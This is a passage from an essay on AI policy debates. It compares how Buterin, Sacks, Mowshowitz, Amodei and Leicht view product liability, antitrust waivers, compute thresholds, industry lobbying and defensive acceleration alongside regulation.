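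In his November essay against plan C, Buterin argues that AI circles around San Francisco have moved from "large-coalition" thinking, or looking for principles everyone could follow, to "small-coalition" thinking, or asking which small group should win. He thinks this shift explains both the crude and the refined arguments for racing ahead. He also has trouble taking seriously the accusation that Chinese laboratories are "distillation attackers" that train their models on the outputs of American ones. Many advocates of speed rely on the threat from China, so Buterin, who originated d/acc, is undermining their case on this point.

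In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander complains that some newer members of the AI safety community see plan C as "some kind of accelerationist plot" to distract people from a global pause. He answers that plan C is only a backup for a pause, which he also wants. This is a fair defence of his motives, but it doesn't settle whether preparing the backup makes the pause less likely. The same uncertainty applies to d/acc.

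### Sacks and product liability

Sacks gave up his White House post in March 2026 but still chairs the president's council of science advisers. He answered Amodei's first essay with an argument that overlaps with Buterin's. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks rejected both an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and a government approval process. He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies.

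Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes Sacks as saying that AI companies should stop asking for an approval process "that supersedes product liability". He has a point, because approval can protect a company from lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court decided that federal approval of certain medical devices blocks many claims under state law, and a company with a government licence for its model might try the same defence. Josh Marshall, who wrote the article, has no sympathy for Sacks but agrees that liability is a key issue, because he thinks big technology companies have spent 25 years leaving others to pay for the harm they cause.

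A legislator can avoid the problem, however, by writing into the law that approval doesn't protect anyone from a lawsuit. Amodei wants this. The European Union is also combining regulation with liability. Axios reports that the EU has begun enforcing its AI Act, under which regulators can fine companies. From 9 December 2026, separate rules will treat software as a product under strict liability, so people harmed by a defect won't have to prove the maker was careless.

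Liability has supporters in most camps, but they want to combine it with different things.

| Person | Who should pay for harm | What else they would accept or want |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Makers of harmful products | Companies slowing down by choice, and perhaps some rules for the largest |
| Buterin | Users first, but also deployers, developers and owners of hacked equipment | A worldwide cut in computing power, if liability proves too weak |
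| Mowshowitz | Developers, perhaps under criminal law | An antitrust waiver, and preparations for monitoring AI |
| Amodei | AI companies, even those that obey the rules | An agency able to stop a training run |

The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* summarises Mowshowitz's version as telling developers to get it right without telling them how. He calls the antitrust waiver the easiest first step, because it would let companies test one another's models and make safety agreements without their lawyers blocking them.

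The waiver exposes a weakness in Sacks's argument. He tells two competitors to agree not to build something, but opposes the legal permission that would make such an agreement safe for them. If he means that each should stop on its own, each has to accept losing customers to the other. Wallstreetcn's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价* reports that he sees the two companies as a duopoly and suspects them of using safety to bargain with the government. This is a reasonable worry about any agreement between dominant firms, and Buterin would probably share it, but someone who holds it could still support a waiver that covers only safety.

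Sacks and Buterin differ most over what should happen if liability isn't enough. Buterin would then want a way to shut down most of the world's AI hardware. Sacks holds developers responsible for safety, and *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News, 2026) quotes him on fears about AI: "I think this is becoming a panic." If he is right, liability may well be enough. It handles cases like the dozen lawsuits that Axios says OpenAI faces over claims that ChatGPT contributed to deaths and other harm, but it is much weaker against a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

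Sacks and Buterin also disagree about China. In June, Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reported Sacks' view that an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves drugs, could make America lose the race, because it leads by only six to nine months and "every month counts". Buterin rejects this reason for speed. It also fits badly with what Sacks wrote in September, since a voluntary slowdown would shrink the lead too. Perhaps he was daring the companies to slow down without expecting them to do it.

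Sacks doesn't oppose every rule. In October he commented on a bill drafted by Anthropic that would treat any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations as frontier AI. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but expected it to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

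Rough arithmetic supports him. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. Then $10^{25}$ operations cost about $14 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same number of operations will cost $3.5 million in four years, which many start-ups could afford. SB 1047 avoided this by covering only models above both a minimum cost and a minimum number of operations. But a minimum cost raises Buterin's objection again, because a cheap model can also be dangerous.

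The fights also concern how much liability AI companies will face. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, describes how the two companies backed opposing bills on liability for AI catastrophes. Leicht describes the accelerationist request for "deployment-focused" regulation in this fight as code for liability shields. Sacks has said that safety is a company's basic duty and no reason to exempt it from liability, so he shouldn't support such shields. His case against requiring approval would fail if companies could also avoid lawsuits.

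None of this makes Sacks a defensive accelerationist. He hasn't claimed the name, and in these statements he doesn't argue for building defences. Many people with no interest in d/acc prefer lawsuits to permits, so the fact that Sacks and Buterin both favour lawsuits is weak evidence that Sacks got the idea from Buterin.

### Policy as communications cover

Leicht, who is sympathetic to the technology industry, comes closest to making the political half of the charge, though he never mentions d/acc. He describes a series of retreats by opponents of AI regulation. They first asked for broad moratoria on state laws, then for narrow exemptions, then said there was a "framework", then had to write one, and ended up half-advocating sweeping social change. He thinks it more likely that such plans are "unachievable by design" and provide "comms cover" for people who oppose everything while claiming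 to support something.

Leicht's main example is OpenAI's Industrial Policy Blueprint, which combines minimal guardrails with extensive efforts to make society more resilient. It also includes ideas such as shorter working weeks and payments to the public. Leicht considers it "fundamentally accelerationist" because it aims to create the conditions for maximum speed and moves the burden of regulation away from OpenAI. The blueprint comes closer than anything else in these disputes to "build defences instead of restricting", although it does accept some restrictions.

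Leicht thinks the blueprint is probably a fig leaf. He suspects that it mainly reassures some policymakers and the company's worried employees, who don't see its lobbying up close. He also credits the company with proposing something of its own, whereas earlier accelerationist plans had selectively endorsed other people's ideas. He would judge its sincerity by how the industry spends its political money. If it meant what it wrote, it would move that money towards legislators who could pass the agenda.

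The record since then is mixed. Leading the Future kept spending against Bores, whose proposals Leicht thinks many people in the industry could accept. But that committee doesn't represent every AI company. OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September, which a company interested only in appearances would be unlikely to do, though its November proposal still included no role for government.

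Accelerationists have good reason to want a more moderate message. In the five national polls from 2026 that Hendrix collected, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. Leicht thinks pro-technology politicians will need an answer by 2028 to opponents who call for a pause. d/acc would be an obvious one, because its supporters take the risks seriously and still promise progress. If it were as useful for cover as alleged, someone at Leading the Future or OpenAI would probably have tried it by now. But they may not know the term, which is much better known among cryptocurrency developers than in Washington, or they may not want the proposals for restraint that Buterin attaches to it.

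Leicht also argues that this cover hurts the people who use it. As long as they deny that any policy is necessary, they can't offer solutions of their own, so others will write the rules after the first serious incident. A lobbyist who praises resilience only to delay a law would have no plan ready when legislators asked how to achieve resilience.

Supporters of AI regulation are also accused of using their arguments as cover. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. Amodei replied to a similar accusation in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). He thinks Silicon Valley libertarians assume that regulation slows technology and protects incumbents, while people elsewhere assume that it restrains corporations. In his view, which of these is true depends on what the regulation contains. He added that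 Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that would slow frontier companies down. One can check this against the text of a bill, as Sacks did with the $10^{25}$ threshold, to see whom it would burden without guessing at anyone's motives.

### Defence alongside regulation and public money

Several advocates of defensive technology also want rules. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, takes this position. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent, whether by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it, or repairing the damage afterwards. The paper argues that controlling which systems exist becomes harder as more developers can build them, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. An opponent of regulation could quote both points, but the paper calls adaptation a complement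 to those controls and includes recommendations for governments.

The Institute for Progress seeks public and philanthropic money for specific defensive projects. This approach addresses Nielsen's complaint about markets and would require more from government than a campaign for deregulation would. However, an AI company could support the spending and still oppose every restriction.

Anthropic has done more to combine defensive work with support for regulation. It gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and its chief executive now wants a law that would let an agency stop the company's training runs. If Congress passed it, Anthropic could no longer treat each advance in its models' defensive abilities as enough reason to build the next model.

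Matt Clifford is the clearest case of someone who adopted a version of the label and also worked on government oversight. He worked on Britain's AI Safety Institute before his def/acc programme. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, isn't a regulator and can't forbid a release, but it has published much of the best evidence on how quickly AI's ability to carry out attacks is improving. Legislators would need that evidence to set a threshold like Amodei's.
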